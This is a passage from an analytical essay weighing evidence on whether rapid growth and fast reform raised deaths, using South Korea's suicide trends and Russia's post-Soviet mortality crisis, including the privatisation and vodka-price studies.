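| 1996–2000 | Crisis from late 1997, then a rebound | 23.7 | 9.3 |
| 2001–05 | Slower growth after the recovery | 30.3 | 13.0 |

South Korea's economy shrank by 5.7 percent in 1998, and unemployment reached 7 percent. The International Monetary Fund lent the country money on the condition that it restructure its economy and loosen its labour market. Until then, jobs had usually been for life, according to *Social inequalities in life expectancy and mortality*. Once layoffs became legal during restructuring, companies replaced regular staff with temporary workers, and less educated people in their forties and fifties were often the first to lose their jobs.

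The slump was short. By 2000 the economy was growing by about 10 percent a year and unemployment had fallen to around 4 percent. The government repaid the last IMF rescue loans in August 2001 and declared the crisis over. The suicide rate then began to climb steeply again. For the whole population, it was 13.7 per 100,000 in 2000, 31.7 in 2011 and 26 in 2021, according to Asia Media International's *SOUTH KOREA* (2023). It rose again to 29.1 in 2024 and fell to 27.8 in 2025 (Choi (2026), *Korea’s suicide crisis may be easing. For teens, it isn’t*). The age-adjusted rate for 2025 was 24.9, more than double the OECD average of 10.9 (Jun (2026), *Suicide leads causes of death among teens to 40s, cancer from 50s*).

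South Korea's suicide rate barely changed over the late 1980s and early 1990s as a whole, though it should have risen if fast growth directly drove people to suicide. However, the early figures may be too low. *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects on Suicide Mortality in South Korea, 1992–2015* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports that death records have improved since 1999, and that officials probably now record as suicides many deaths they would once have called accidents. It also dates the start of the increase to 1991, six years before the crisis. So the suicide rate may have risen somewhat late in the boom, and better record-keeping may explain some of the increase after 2000.

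### The same crisis in six economies

The best evidence on the crisis comes from comparing South Korea with its neighbours. *Was the economic crisis 1997-1998 responsible for rising suicide rates* (Shu-Sen Chang, Gunnell and colleagues, 2009) uses death records from six Asian economies between 1985 and 2006. From 1997 to 1998, the suicide rate among men rose by 45 percent in South Korea, 44 percent in Hong Kong and 39 percent in Japan. Women's rates rose less. Together, the three had 10,400 more suicides in 1998 than in 1997.

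Taiwan and Singapore, where the crisis did less damage to output and jobs, had no similar increase, and Singapore's rate fell steadily throughout the period. (Thailand's rate rose among men, but its data were incomplete.) Unemployment accounted for part of the increase among men. Japan's jump is especially hard to attribute to fast growth, because its economy had been stagnating since the early 1990s.

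Rising unemployment does not always raise suicide. Kwon and colleagues note that suicide did not increase in Finland during its deep recession in the 1990s, even though unemployment rose more there than in South Korea. They suspect that differences in people's social networks explain the contrast. Better unemployment benefits in Finland could also be a reason.

Hong and Knapp (2014) looked at growth more directly in *Impact of macro-level socio-economic factors on rising suicide rates in South Korea*. They followed South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan from 1980 to 2009 and found that faster growth generally went with fewer suicides, particularly among people of working age. All five are on the *Growth Report*'s list of long booms, but only South Korea's suicide rate trended upward over the three decades. The rise was clearest among people aged 65 and over, whose suicide rates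 were falling in the other four.

This is good evidence that a year of fast growth doesn't raise suicide in that year, but much weaker evidence about harm that takes longer to appear. Hong and Knapp compared changes from year to year, because two things that both rise for decades will look related even if they are not. That method would miss the harm if growth in the 1970s left people without support in the 2000s.

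### A sudden rise and a slow one

The figures by age suggest that South Korea had two different increases. The rates below are from Kwon and colleagues.

| Men aged | 1986–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 | 2001–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| 40–44 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 60–64 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 42.3 | 65.2 |
| 75–79 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 69.6 | 127.0 |

Among men in their early forties, over 70 percent of the increase in the suicide rate after 1991–95 had happened by 1996–2000, the period that includes the crisis. Men in their late seventies, few of whom could have lost a job to restructuring, had less than 40 percent of their increase by then and the rest during the recovery. The rate for women in their late seventies followed a similar pattern, rising from 16.7 to 26.2 and then 54.7.

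The suicide rate grew fastest among the old, whether one counts extra deaths or percentages. Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the increase was proportionally greater among the young seems to contradict this table, but they mean that suicide came to make up a much larger share of young people's deaths. Among men in their late twenties, the suicide rate rose by only 15 percent between the first period and the last, while deaths from all other causes fell by two-thirds.

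### Class and occupation

Suicide rates also rose much more among less educated people, though they rose at nearly every level of education. Lee, Khang and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in Educational Differentials in Suicide Mortality between 1993-2006 in Korea*, matched death certificates to census figures and estimated the gap in suicide rates between the least and most educated. For men aged 45 to 54, the gap grew from 42 per 100,000 before the crisis to 83 in 1998–2002 and 122 in 2003–2006. For women of the same age, it grew from 6 to 22.

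The gap kept widening after the economy recovered, as one would expect if the crisis had permanently changed who had a secure job. The share of urban households in relative poverty, with less than half the median income, also rose from about 9 percent before the crisis to around 12 percent during it, and was still above 12 percent in 2006.

Suicide trends by occupation only partly fit the crisis explanation. According to Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Suicide Trends over Time by Occupation in Korea*, suicide among working people aged 20 to 59 peaked around 1998, 2003 and 2008–10. Among men, the average rate from 1993 to 2016 was 63 per 100,000 in farming, fishing and forestry, 39 among unskilled manual workers and 14 among both managers and skilled manual workers. The worst year for skilled manual workers was 1998, as the crisis explanation predicts, but for farm workers it was 2004.

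Yoon and colleagues suggest that debt caused the 2003 peak. The government had encouraged credit card use to revive spending after the crisis, and spending on bank cards grew sevenfold in four years. By 2003, 3.7 million people had defaulted. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is right, some of the later deaths came from the way the government sped up the recovery.

Managers and office workers were doing worse by the end. *Mortality inequalities by occupational class among men* finds that the usual European pattern, in which manual workers die younger, no longer holds in South Korea. But the occupations of the dead come from death certificates and those of the living from the census, and families may report a higher-status job for a dead relative than that relative would have. *Analysis of factors contributing to occupational health inequality in Korea* reports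 this objection to the reversed pattern, and it also applies to Yoon and colleagues' figures. Education is harder to misreport in this way, so it is probably the better measure of class.

### Compressed modernity

The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls South Korea's path *compressed modernity*, meaning that changes that took centuries in Western countries happened there in a few decades. The publisher's description of Chang's *The Logic of Compressed Modernity* lists "exceptionally high suicide rates" among the harmful effects, along with conflict between generations and overloaded families.

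Chang's earlier paper, *The State and Families in South Korea's Compressed Fertility Transition*, makes the argument about families most clearly. After colonial rule and war, Koreans could not rely on the state or their neighbours, so they relied on relatives. Governments then used this reliance to industrialise. They left families to pay for education, nursing and old age, and spent public money on industry and the military instead. In 1998 social security made up 10.9 percent of the government's budget, compared with 19.6 percent in Japan and 18.1 percent in Mexico.

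Meanwhile, the conditions that had made family support possible were disappearing. The urban share of the population rose from 28 percent in 1960 to 74 percent in 1990. Women's life expectancy rose by 21 years between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, so parents needed help for much longer. Most people still said children had a duty to support their parents, but fewer did, and many older parents no longer wanted to live with their children. Chang also thinks these burdens led people to marry later and have fewer children.

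Suppose a man was born in 1935 and worked through the boom. He supported his own parents, as custom required, and spent what was left on his children's schooling, expecting them to look after him in return. He turned 65 in 2000. His children lived in a city, had their own children to pay for, and might have lost their jobs in 1998. The main pension scheme had started too late to give him much. If the same change had taken a century, family support might have faded slowly enough for pensions to take its place. This is Polanyi's argument again, with pensions as the part of society that adjusts too slowly.

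It also explains how fast growth could do harm without raising suicide during the boom. The damage would appear when the generation that had paid for everyone else grew old. A crisis could trigger it by ruining the adult children their parents depended on, and the International Psychogeriatric Association describes this happening after 1997.

### Does the evidence fit?

Poverty among the elderly is a plausible explanation for the rise in suicide. According to the Fulbright researcher Hyesung Oh, only about a quarter of people aged 65 and over received an old-age pension in 2007, and 45 percent were in relative poverty, compared with about 15 percent of the whole population. *Changes in the Suicide Rate of Older Adults* reports that the elderly poverty rate rose from 28.7 percent in 1996 to 40.8 percent in 2014. The OECD average is 13 percent.

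The theory also predicts that certain generations should be at higher risk. Jeon, Reither and Masters (2016), in *A population-based analysis of increasing rates of suicide mortality*, tried to separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. They found the highest risk among people born between the 1930s and the 1960s, most of whom worked during the boom. But these three effects cannot be fully separated. The usual model is:

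log(suicide rate) = A(age) + P(year) + C(birth year)

Because year = age + birth year, adding k × year to the period effect (P) while subtracting k × age from the age effect (A) and k × birth year from the birth-year effect (C) leaves the predictions unchanged, whatever the value of k. Jeon and colleagues used a statistical rule to pick one value, and Park and colleagues tried three. With all three, suicide risk by birth year followed an upside-down U, but whether it rose or fell overall from one generation to the next depended on the value of k.

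People born in those decades also lived through the Second World War or the Korean War, or grew up in their aftermath, and hardship in childhood could have had lasting effects on them. The simpler figures from Kwon and colleagues suggest that this doesn't fully explain their suicide rates. Men born between 1939 and 1943 had a rate of 19.9 per 100,000 in their late forties and 22.0 in their early fifties, which was ordinary for their age. The rate then rose to 37.8 and later to 65.2. Even if their childhoods made them vulnerable, something in the late 1990s and 2000s must have triggered the rise.

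Pensions offer a more direct test, because if the lack of a state income was the problem, providing one should reduce suicide. In 2008 the government introduced a small tax-funded pension, partly to make up for cuts to the main scheme (*Social engagement and health in an aging society*), and in 2014 it raised the payments. Hospital records from 2011 to 2017 show that suicide attempts fell among people aged 65 to 69, who could claim the pension, relative to people aged 60 to 64, who could not. Suicide among the elderly has also declined. *'A national crisis'* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reports that suicides fell among old people in 2024, while they rose by 13 percent among men in their thirties to fifties.

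However, the government also banned the weedkiller paraquat in 2011–12. Cha, Chang and colleagues (2019) found in *Trends in pesticide suicide in South Korea, 1983–2014* that the pesticide suicide rate then fell by 28 percent a year for three years. About 2,700 people a year had died this way in 2006–10, so the drop probably saved more than 1,500 lives a year. That could be at least half of the fall in suicide between 2011 and 2021. The ban had its largest effect on old people in the countryside, the same group that pensions should have helped most.

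### Other explanations for the later rise

Pesticides also contributed to the increase. Deaths from them rose by about 30 percent a year from 2000 to 2003 and peaked at 3,530 in 2004. That increase made up nearly two-fifths of the extra suicides between 2000 and 2004. But the share of people living on farms was shrinking and pesticide sales did not surge too, so easier access is unlikely to have started the rise. When Cha and colleagues added deaths that officials might have misclassified, the sudden surge became a steadier rise that began in 1991.

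Cha and colleagues found that divorce was the only factor still linked to pesticide suicide after they adjusted for the others, and Hong and Knapp linked divorce to suicide among older people. The divorce rate rose from 1.1 per 1,000 people in 1990 to 2.8 in 2001. Few people in their late seventies were getting divorced, so the rate may reflect a wider weakening of family ties, as Chang's account would suggest. Or the same money troubles that drove some people to suicide may have led couples to separate.

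The media probably matter more for younger people. Park and colleagues blame some of the increase in the late 2000s on a series of celebrity suicides. Doctors told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the death of the actor Lee Sun-kyun in December 2023 affected middle-aged men. These men were also struggling with debt and failing businesses as the economy stagnated. The teenage suicide rate reached 8.6 per 100,000 in 2025, the highest since records began in 1983. Growth is now far slower than it was in the 1980s, so it is hard to blame these recent increases on fast growth.

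### Would slower growth have helped?

Even if Chang is right about South Korea, rapid growth did not have to lead to more suicide among old people. Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan industrialised about as quickly, and suicide among their old people fell, as it did in China. South Korea could also have introduced a tax-funded pension much earlier, since such a pension does not require people to pay in for decades first. Mexico was poorer and still devoted a larger share of its budget to social security. The speed of change made a pension more urgent, but the South Korean government chose to leave the support of old people to their families.

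Slower growth would also have led to some deaths. Between 1986–90 and 2001–05, the suicide rate among men under 80 rose by 15 per 100,000, while their death rate from all causes fell by 409 per 100,000. Kwon and colleagues attribute that fall to economic development, better hygiene, medical advances and wider health insurance. If growth caused even a tenth of it, growth prevented more than twice as many deaths among these men as the increase in suicide added.

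## Did faster reform cost more lives after the Soviet Union fell?

Faster reform may have cost some lives in Russia, but it probably explains only a small part of the country's rise in deaths. The best evidence comes from 20 Russian factory towns, where men died at a somewhat higher rate if the town's main employer was privatized quickly. But deaths also rose sharply in Belarus, which reformed slowly, and hardly rose in Poland, which lifted most price controls almost at once. The effect of speed is hard to isolate because reform, a collapse in output and a steep fall in the price of vodka all happened within a few years.

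### Who died, and of what

Between 1990 and 1994, the death rate among working-age men in Russia rose by 74 percent, from 759 to 1,324 per 100,000. Male life expectancy at birth fell from 63.8 to 57.6 years. Brainerd (2001), in *Economic reform and mortality in the former Soviet Union*, reports a similar rise in deaths in Belarus, Ukraine and the three Baltic countries, and calls the region a "mortality belt". Poland, Romania, Hungary and the Czech and Slovak Republics had little or no increase, although their economies shrank too.

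Azarova and colleagues cite an estimate of 7 million extra deaths in the former Soviet states between 1990 and 1995, 4 million of them in Russia. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* gives 10 million for all the formerly communist countries of Europe between 1990 and 2000. Both totals are uncertain because nobody knows how many people would have died without the crisis.

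This crisis mainly killed middle-aged men, whereas hunger and failing hospitals usually kill the very young and the very old first. Treisman's *Alcohol and early death in Russia* (2008) reports that the death rate for men aged 40 to 44 doubled in four years, from 7.6 to 15.2 per thousand, while infant mortality was lower in 2005 than in 1990. Surveys from the worst years of the slump found that more Russians were gaining weight than losing it.

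By Brainerd's count, circulatory diseases such as heart disease and strokes made up 49 percent of the increase in Russian deaths up to 1994, and injuries, including those from accidents and violence, made up 26 percent. Suicide alone accounted for only 3.5 percent, though in Belarus it made up 16 percent of the increase among people of working age. Deaths from alcohol poisoning more than tripled in Russia. Heavy drinking probably also contributed to many of the heart deaths, because a binge can stop a weakened heart. In Moscow, deaths from heart disease, accidents and violence were more common on Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays.

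Most researchers therefore agree that alcohol killed many of these men, but they disagree about why Russians started drinking so much more and whether slower reform would have prevented it.

### The case against mass privatisation

After communism, governments had to free prices, open their countries to trade and find private owners for state firms. Supporters of *shock therapy*, which meant doing this quickly, expected workers and money to move from arms factories into more useful industries. In 1992, the economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs foresaw large gains in living standards within a few years (quoted in Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021, *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis*). Gradualists wanted new firms and safety nets in place before the old ones disappeared.

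A country could carry out one kind of reform quickly and another slowly. Poland freed most prices in January 1990 but took much longer to sell its large state firms. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and began handing out vouchers for shares in state firms later that year.

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared the death rates of men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state enterprises to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to people inside the firms. After adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other conditions, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 percent higher death rate (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7).

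They suggested that job losses were part of the reason, because mass privatisation also went with a 56 percent rise in male unemployment. The link between privatisation and deaths was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a social organisation, and it was no longer statistically significant where over 45 percent did. This fits Olson's argument that rapid change does harm by pulling people out of the groups that support them.

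But the rise in unemployment looks too small to explain the deaths directly. If male unemployment rose from 5 to about 8 percent, the newly unemployed would have had to die at more than five times the rate of other men to raise deaths among all men by 12.8 percent. In the Russian towns that Azarova and colleagues later studied, men without work died at only 1.4 times the rate of unskilled manual workers. If privatisation did raise deaths by 12.8 percent, it must also have harmed many men who kept their jobs.

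### The reanalysis

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to replicate the result and published their objections in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They pointed out that the link existed only in the former Soviet Union, not in central and eastern Europe. They also recoded the measure of mass privatisation to match its published definition, allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths, and adjusted for each country's long-term trend in mortality. Each change alone made the link much weaker, and any two together removed it.

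Allowing for a delay undermines the original result less than it seems to. Most towns in the later Russian study began privatising in 1993. Russian deaths peaked in 1994 and then fell until 1998, so a two-year delay pairs privatisation with falling deaths. Earle and Gehlbach thought an immediate effect implausible, but a man who loses his job can drink himself to death within months. The mismatch between the published definition and the data is harder to defend than the lack of a delay.

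In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) also compared regions within Russia. They found no evidence that privatisation raised mortality in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that it did so through unemployment. The timing also weakens the case against privatisation, because Russia's overall death rate had already made about a fifth of its climb from the 1990 level to the 1994 peak by 1992, before most firms had changed hands. The link across countries is weak evidence that fast privatisation killed people, since it disappears after modest changes to the analysis.

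### Cheap vodka

In May 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking. The government cut alcohol production, raised prices by about 25 percent two years in a row, banned shops from selling vodka before 2 p.m. on working days and fined people for being drunk at work. By 1988, state alcohol sales had fallen by more than half. Some people turned to home-made spirits, but these replaced only part of the lost sales. The campaign officially ended in October 1988, though drinking did not return to its old level until the early 1990s.

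Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, followed 77 Russian regions from 1970 to 2000. In the regions where people had drunk most before the campaign, deaths fell most during it and rose most in the early 1990s. The researchers estimate that the campaign prevented about 1.6 million deaths, and that its end led to 2.15 million extra deaths between 1992 and 1995. Some of the people the campaign saved were heavy drinkers in poor health, who may have died a few years later instead. Adjusting for each region's income, employment and private manufacturing changed the results little.

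That estimate is too large to take literally. Russia had about 2.11 million more deaths over those four years than it would have had at the 1989 level, so the end of the campaign would account for slightly more than all of them. The estimate is less than half of the extra deaths in 1992 and almost 40 percent more than the extra deaths in 1995. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are wide. The economic collapse may also have increased drinking most in regions where people already drank heavily. If so, their method would attribute some of the deaths caused by the slump to the end of the campaign.

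Treisman puts more weight on the price of vodka, which fell by 77 percent relative to other prices between December 1990 and December 1994. Most prices soared after January 1992, but national and regional politicians held down the price of vodka because they feared a backlash. Deaths rose most when and where vodka became most affordable. The country's mostly Muslim regions, where drinking is less accepted, had much smaller increases in deaths. In Dagestan the death rate fell slightly between 1990 and 2005.

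Treisman also found that deaths fell in the years when Russians reported the most despair, and rose as they became more content. In the early 1990s, people who drank to excess tended to be more satisfied and better paid than others. This is a serious objection to the idea that rapid change drove men to drink by making them miserable. But the men in the worst state were probably the least likely to answer surveys, so the evidence doesn't rule out despair as a cause of many deaths.

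Scheiring and colleagues dispute the role of prices. After adjusting for wages and other conditions, they found that people in Russia drank slightly more where alcohol was more expensive. They also cite research in which drinkers switched to home-made spirits when vodka prices rose, so their total alcohol intake hardly changed. However, their drinking figures cover whole regions, and such figures are unreliable in Russia because so much alcohol is home-made or sold illegally.

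Vodka became cheap partly because of how Russia reformed. Politicians controlled its price while other prices multiplied. If the government had freed prices over ten years, the gap between vodka and other prices would have opened more slowly. But it could also have reformed just as fast and taxed vodka heavily. On Treisman's account, better alcohol policy could have saved lives without slower reform.

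### Ten fast towns and ten slow ones

Vodka policy and the anti-alcohol campaign affected all of Russia, so comparing Russian towns with each other removes much of their influence. Azarova and colleagues made this comparison as part of PrivMort, a European project on privatisation and mortality. They chose 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on one big employer. Each town had between 5,000 and 100,000 people in 1991. Its main enterprise employed more than 7.5 percent of the population and was at least three times as large as the second largest.

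In each of the ten fast towns, the main enterprise sold at least 90 percent of its shares within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998. In each of the ten slow towns, it sold less than half of its shares in any two consecutive years. The researchers left out towns in between to maximize the contrast.

They paired the towns using propensity score matching. This method estimates how likely each town was to privatise quickly, given its conditions before the reforms, and pairs each fast town with the slow town whose estimated likelihood is closest. The eight conditions were population, the share of people too young or old to work, health services, housing, pollution, death rate, alcohol poisoning and wages.

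Between November 2014 and March 2015, interviewers called at every fourth home along randomly chosen routes. They asked people about their parents, their two eldest siblings and, for women, their first husband or long-term partner. The 13,932 valid interviews covered 38,339 relatives. About half of these relatives met the conditions for the main analysis, such as living in the town for most of the 1990s and being aged 20 to 69 in 1992.

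Between 1992 and 1998, 534 of 5,018 men in the fast towns died (10.6 percent), compared with 656 of 7,068 in the slow towns (9.3 percent). The table shows how much higher the death rate was in the fast towns after different adjustments, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

| Adjusted for | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15% (3 to 29) | 16% (−5 to 40) |
| Age, education and occupation | 17% (5 to 31) | 17% (−3 to 42) |
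| All of these, plus poverty, marriage, drinking and smoking | 13% (1 to 26) | 18% (−3 to 43) |

If the 13 percent figure is right and privatisation caused the difference, about 61 of the 534 deaths in the fast towns would not have happened at the slower pace. The estimates for women are as large as those for men, but only 406 women died, so the difference between fast and slow towns for women could be due to chance.

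### How well the result holds up

Two checks support the finding. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation. They also did not differ among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere. So families in the fast towns do not seem to have been less healthy to begin with, and something about living there in the 1990s probably mattered.

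It's less clear that the *speed* of privatisation caused this. Suppose the factory in town A sells 95 percent of its shares in 1993 and 1994. The factory in town B sells 20 percent a year and is fully private by the end of 1997. The factory in town C sells 30 percent and then stops. The study counts both B and C as slow. Comparing A with B would show the effect of speed, but comparing A with C would mainly show the effect of private ownership.

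Between 1999 and 2006, men in the fast towns still died at an 18 percent higher rate than men in the slow towns, after adjustment for age, education and occupation. Fast privatisation might have done lasting damage, but the gap would also persist if many of the slow towns never sold most of their factory, so the later deaths do not settle the question.

With only 20 towns, the result is less certain than one would expect from the number of interviews. Men in the same town share a hospital, a water supply and a factory, so data on thousands of them provide less information than data on the same number of men spread across the country. When Azarova and colleagues allowed for differences between individual towns, the range around their 17 percent estimate widened from 5–31 percent to 1–36 percent. They don't report the same check for the 13 percent estimate. If its range widened by as much,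 it would run from about 3 percent fewer deaths to 31 percent more, which includes the possibility of no effect.

Relying on memories from two decades earlier is a smaller problem for the main result. People rarely forget whether their father or brother died in the 1990s, though they may get the year wrong. They are less likely to remember accurately how much he drank. Families with no survivors could not take part, which would hide some deaths. These errors would create a false difference only if they were more common in one group of towns than in the other, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

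Unemployment does not explain the gap. About 13 percent of men were out of work in the 1990s in both the fast and the slow towns, and adjusting for education and occupation, including unemployment, made the gap slightly larger. These findings count against Stuckler and colleagues' explanation and against a simple version of Polanyi's argument, in which people die because they lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones.

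Drinking may explain a little of the difference in deaths. In the fast towns, 15 percent of men drank at least several times a week, compared with 12 percent in the slow towns. The estimate fell from 17 to 13 percent when the researchers adjusted for drinking, smoking, poverty and marriage. If privatisation caused some of the drinking, adjusting for it removes part of the harm they were trying to measure.

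Another possible explanation is the loss of services. Before the reforms, the main enterprise in such a town often provided housing, health care, nurseries and holidays for its workers' families. New owners usually stopped paying for these, and local governments could not afford to replace them. This would hurt families even if no one lost a job, much as the end of the "iron rice bowl" did in China. Azarova and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no figures on services in each town.

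Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017), in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, a commentary published alongside the study, suggest that the towns that privatised slowly may have been privileged. The government at first banned the sale of some enterprises, and the towns around them kept their favoured position, including central supplies of goods, for longer. Azarova and colleagues argue in the study that politics determined the pace of privatisation, not the condition of firms or towns. But political choices can still favour some towns. The state may have kept placing orders with the factories it wanted to keep, which would have given their towns a shallower slump as well as slower privatisation. The matching could not correct for this, because it used conditions from before the slump.

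Vlassov and Vishnevsky also suggest that young, healthy people may have moved away from the fast towns with their families. The study left out anyone who had moved away, so their absence would make the remaining men look sicker. But if widows and their children left after a father's death, the study would have missed some deaths in the fast towns.

Their remaining objection is that the anti-alcohol campaign had only delayed many of the deaths that occurred in the early 1990s. This matters for the size of the national crisis, but it can't easily explain a gap between the towns, because the campaign reached both groups of towns and their death rates were similar while it lasted.

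Even if the whole 13 percent is real, the slow towns probably had a mortality crisis too. Nationally, the death rate for men aged 40 to 44 averaged about 60 percent above its 1990 level between 1992 and 1998. If these towns followed the national pattern, and the two groups were the same size, deaths would have risen by about 50 percent in the slow towns and 70 percent in the fast ones. Most of the crisis must have had causes other than fast privatisation. The study makes some effect likely, but 20 towns are too few to support the PrivMort team's claim, in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, that it had "laid to rest the controversy" over privatisation and mortality.

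### Lost factory jobs in Hungary and Russia

In another study, many of the same researchers looked at the loss of industrial jobs instead of the sale of firms. Scheiring and colleagues collected data on 42,800 people in 52 Hungarian towns between 1989 and 1995. Men in the 16 towns that lost at least half their industrial jobs had 21 percent higher odds of dying than men in the other 36. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference between 1985 and 1988, before the losses.

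This is good evidence that losing factories causes deaths, but it doesn't show that losing them faster causes more deaths. The places that changed fastest also changed most, as in the Chinese study that used satellite images.

In Russia, the researchers followed 514 towns from 1991 to 1999. Each 1 percent fall in industrial employment was associated with about 0.5 more deaths a year per 100,000 people. The median town lost 39 percent of its industrial jobs, which implies about 20 extra deaths a year per 100,000. Russia's overall death rate rose by about 330 per 100,000 over the same period, so by this estimate lost industrial jobs account for only around 6 percent of the increase.

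That figure may be too low because Russian factories often kept workers on without paying them properly. Industrial output fell by 35 percent between 1990 and 1993, but industrial employment fell by only 9 percent. A man who was officially employed might have gone months without a full wage.

Hungary did the opposite. Its firms cut jobs quickly, and manufacturing employment fell by 53 percent between 1987 and 1995. In Russia, industrial employment fell by 46 percent over a longer period, from 1987 to 1999. If the speed of job losses were the main cause of death, Hungary should have had the worse crisis. But male life expectancy fell by 1.5 years in Hungary between 1988 and 1994, and by 7 years in Russia between 1988 and 1995. (Brainerd describes Hungary's life expectancy as rising almost continually after its reforms began, so even the smaller fall depends on the starting year.)

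Scheiring and colleagues think Hungary's welfare system explains much of the difference between Hungary and Russia. Unemployed Hungarians received 70 percent of their previous pay for the first six months and could claim benefits for up to two years. Many older workers retired early. In Russia, only 12 percent of the unemployed received any help in 1992, and the average benefit the following year was 12 percent of the average wage. In the Hungarian towns, higher registered unemployment was associated with slightly lower odds of dying, perhaps because only people who registered could claim benefits. But Hungarian incomes also fell much less than Russian ones, and Hungary did not have Russia's pattern of binge drinking, so the welfare system may explain only part of the difference.

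*The Wounds of Post-Socialism*, a study of these Hungarian towns, found that women in towns where the state kept its firms for longer had 26 percent lower odds of dying between 1995 and 2004 than women in towns where domestic private owners dominated. Like the Russian result, this difference could reflect which firms the state chose to keep.

### Life satisfaction and height

Treisman's comparison with Russian surveys shows that deaths can be a misleading guide to how most people felt. According to IZA's *Life satisfaction gap between transition countries and the west is closing*, life satisfaction in the formerly communist countries fell sharply in the 1990s, along with incomes. It then began to recover, but more slowly than GDP. Life satisfaction in China similarly fell and then recovered, although output there did not collapse.

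For years afterwards, people in these countries were less satisfied than people elsewhere with similar incomes. Economists call this the *transition happiness gap*. In *(Un)Happiness in Transition*, Guriev (2007) finds that worse public services, an unstable economy and skills that no longer matched the available jobs explained much of the gap. The rest arose because people with high incomes were more likely to refuse to answer surveys in the transition countries, so the surveys missed many of those who had gained most from the reforms.

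Guriev and Melnikov (2018) report in *Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries* that the gap had closed by 2016, about 25 years after the reforms began. It closed partly because satisfaction rose in the transition countries and partly because it fell in the comparison countries. Young, educated people on middle incomes accounted for most of the convergence. This suggests that many of the older people who had lost out never fully recovered, and that the average improved partly because younger people with more useful skills took their place.

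If outdated skills were a large part of the problem, slower change might have helped. A 50-year-old Soviet engineer could have kept working until retirement while younger people trained for new jobs. But the old factories would have had to stay open, and many had lost their customers and suppliers when the Soviet system broke up. IZA World of Labor's *The happiness gap between transition and non-transition countries* reports that economic and political stability affects life satisfaction in these countries more than growth does, which fits the idea that upheaval did harm apart from its effect on incomes.

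Height is an objective measure of wellbeing, since poor nutrition and illness early in life can make people shorter as adults. Adsera, Dalla Pozza and colleagues (2021), in *Height and well-being during the transition from plan to market*, found that people born around the start of the transition are about 1 centimetre shorter than those born earlier or later. The likely reasons include the fall in GDP and worse health care. The study offers no direct evidence that the effect was larger where reforms were faster.

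*Height and Well-Being During the Transition from Plan to Market* (Adserà, Dalla Pozza and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that people who were infants during the transition are now better educated and more satisfied with their lives than others. They grew up in time to benefit from the new economy. Their parents went through most of the disruption, and a parent who lost a career at 45 had far less time to benefit.

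### Did the fast reformers fare worse?

Nobody can say for certain whether life satisfaction fell further in the fast-reforming countries, because most of them had no comparable surveys from before the reforms. Death records do go back far enough. The death data in the table come from Brainerd, except Hungary's, which come from Scheiring and colleagues.

| Country | Part of the Soviet Union? | Pace of reform | Deaths in the early 1990s |
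|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No | Fast on prices, slower on large firms | Little or no rise |
| Czech Republic | No | Fast, including vouchers for shares | Little or no rise |
| Hungary | No | More gradual privatisation | Male life expectancy fell by 1.5 years |
| Estonia | Yes | Fast | Steep rise |
| Russia | Yes | Fast, including vouchers for shares | Steep rise |
| Belarus | Yes | Slow | Steep rise |

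Deaths rose steeply in both fast and slow reformers that had been part of the Soviet Union, and much less in both fast and slow reformers outside it. The Czech Republic fits the argument against mass privatisation especially poorly, because it gave away shares in much of its industry within a few years and life expectancy still rose. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts that defenders of shock therapy made a similar point about Poland. But Poland was slow to sell its large firms, so it supports freeing prices quickly more than it supports selling firms quickly.

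In *Mass privatization and mortality in small and medium sized industrial towns*, Irdam, Azarova and colleagues from the PrivMort project compared towns in Russia and Belarus and concluded that a strong state and slow reform had protected Belarusians. They write that Belarus had no shock like Russia's, but this is hard to reconcile with Brainerd's figures, which put Belarus in the mortality belt with a similar increase in deaths. Belarus may have had a milder crisis than Russia, but slow reform did not prevent a crisis there.

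Other things the former Soviet countries shared could also explain the rise in deaths. They had all been through the anti-alcohol campaign, and Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the rise was smaller in those with large Muslim populations. Their slumps also tended to be deeper and longer. Brainerd found that across 22 countries, more men killed themselves when incomes and employment fell, and that these falls accounted for nearly a third of the rise in male suicide in the 1990s. But incomes also dropped sharply in eastern Europe without a similar mortality crisis, so a slump alone was not enough to cause one.

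Reform could still have affected deaths by making the slump worse. Azarova and colleagues cite research finding that firms that went through mass privatisation produced less, employed fewer people and paid less tax, and that countries that used it grew more slowly. If this is right, adjusting for income, as Stuckler and colleagues did, hides some of the harm. But Belarus avoided mass privatisation and its output still collapsed, partly because it had depended on trade with the rest of the Soviet Union. Slow reform could avoid the disruption of a rushed sale, but it could not prevent the damage from losing that trade.

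## Does rapid growth weaken trust between people?

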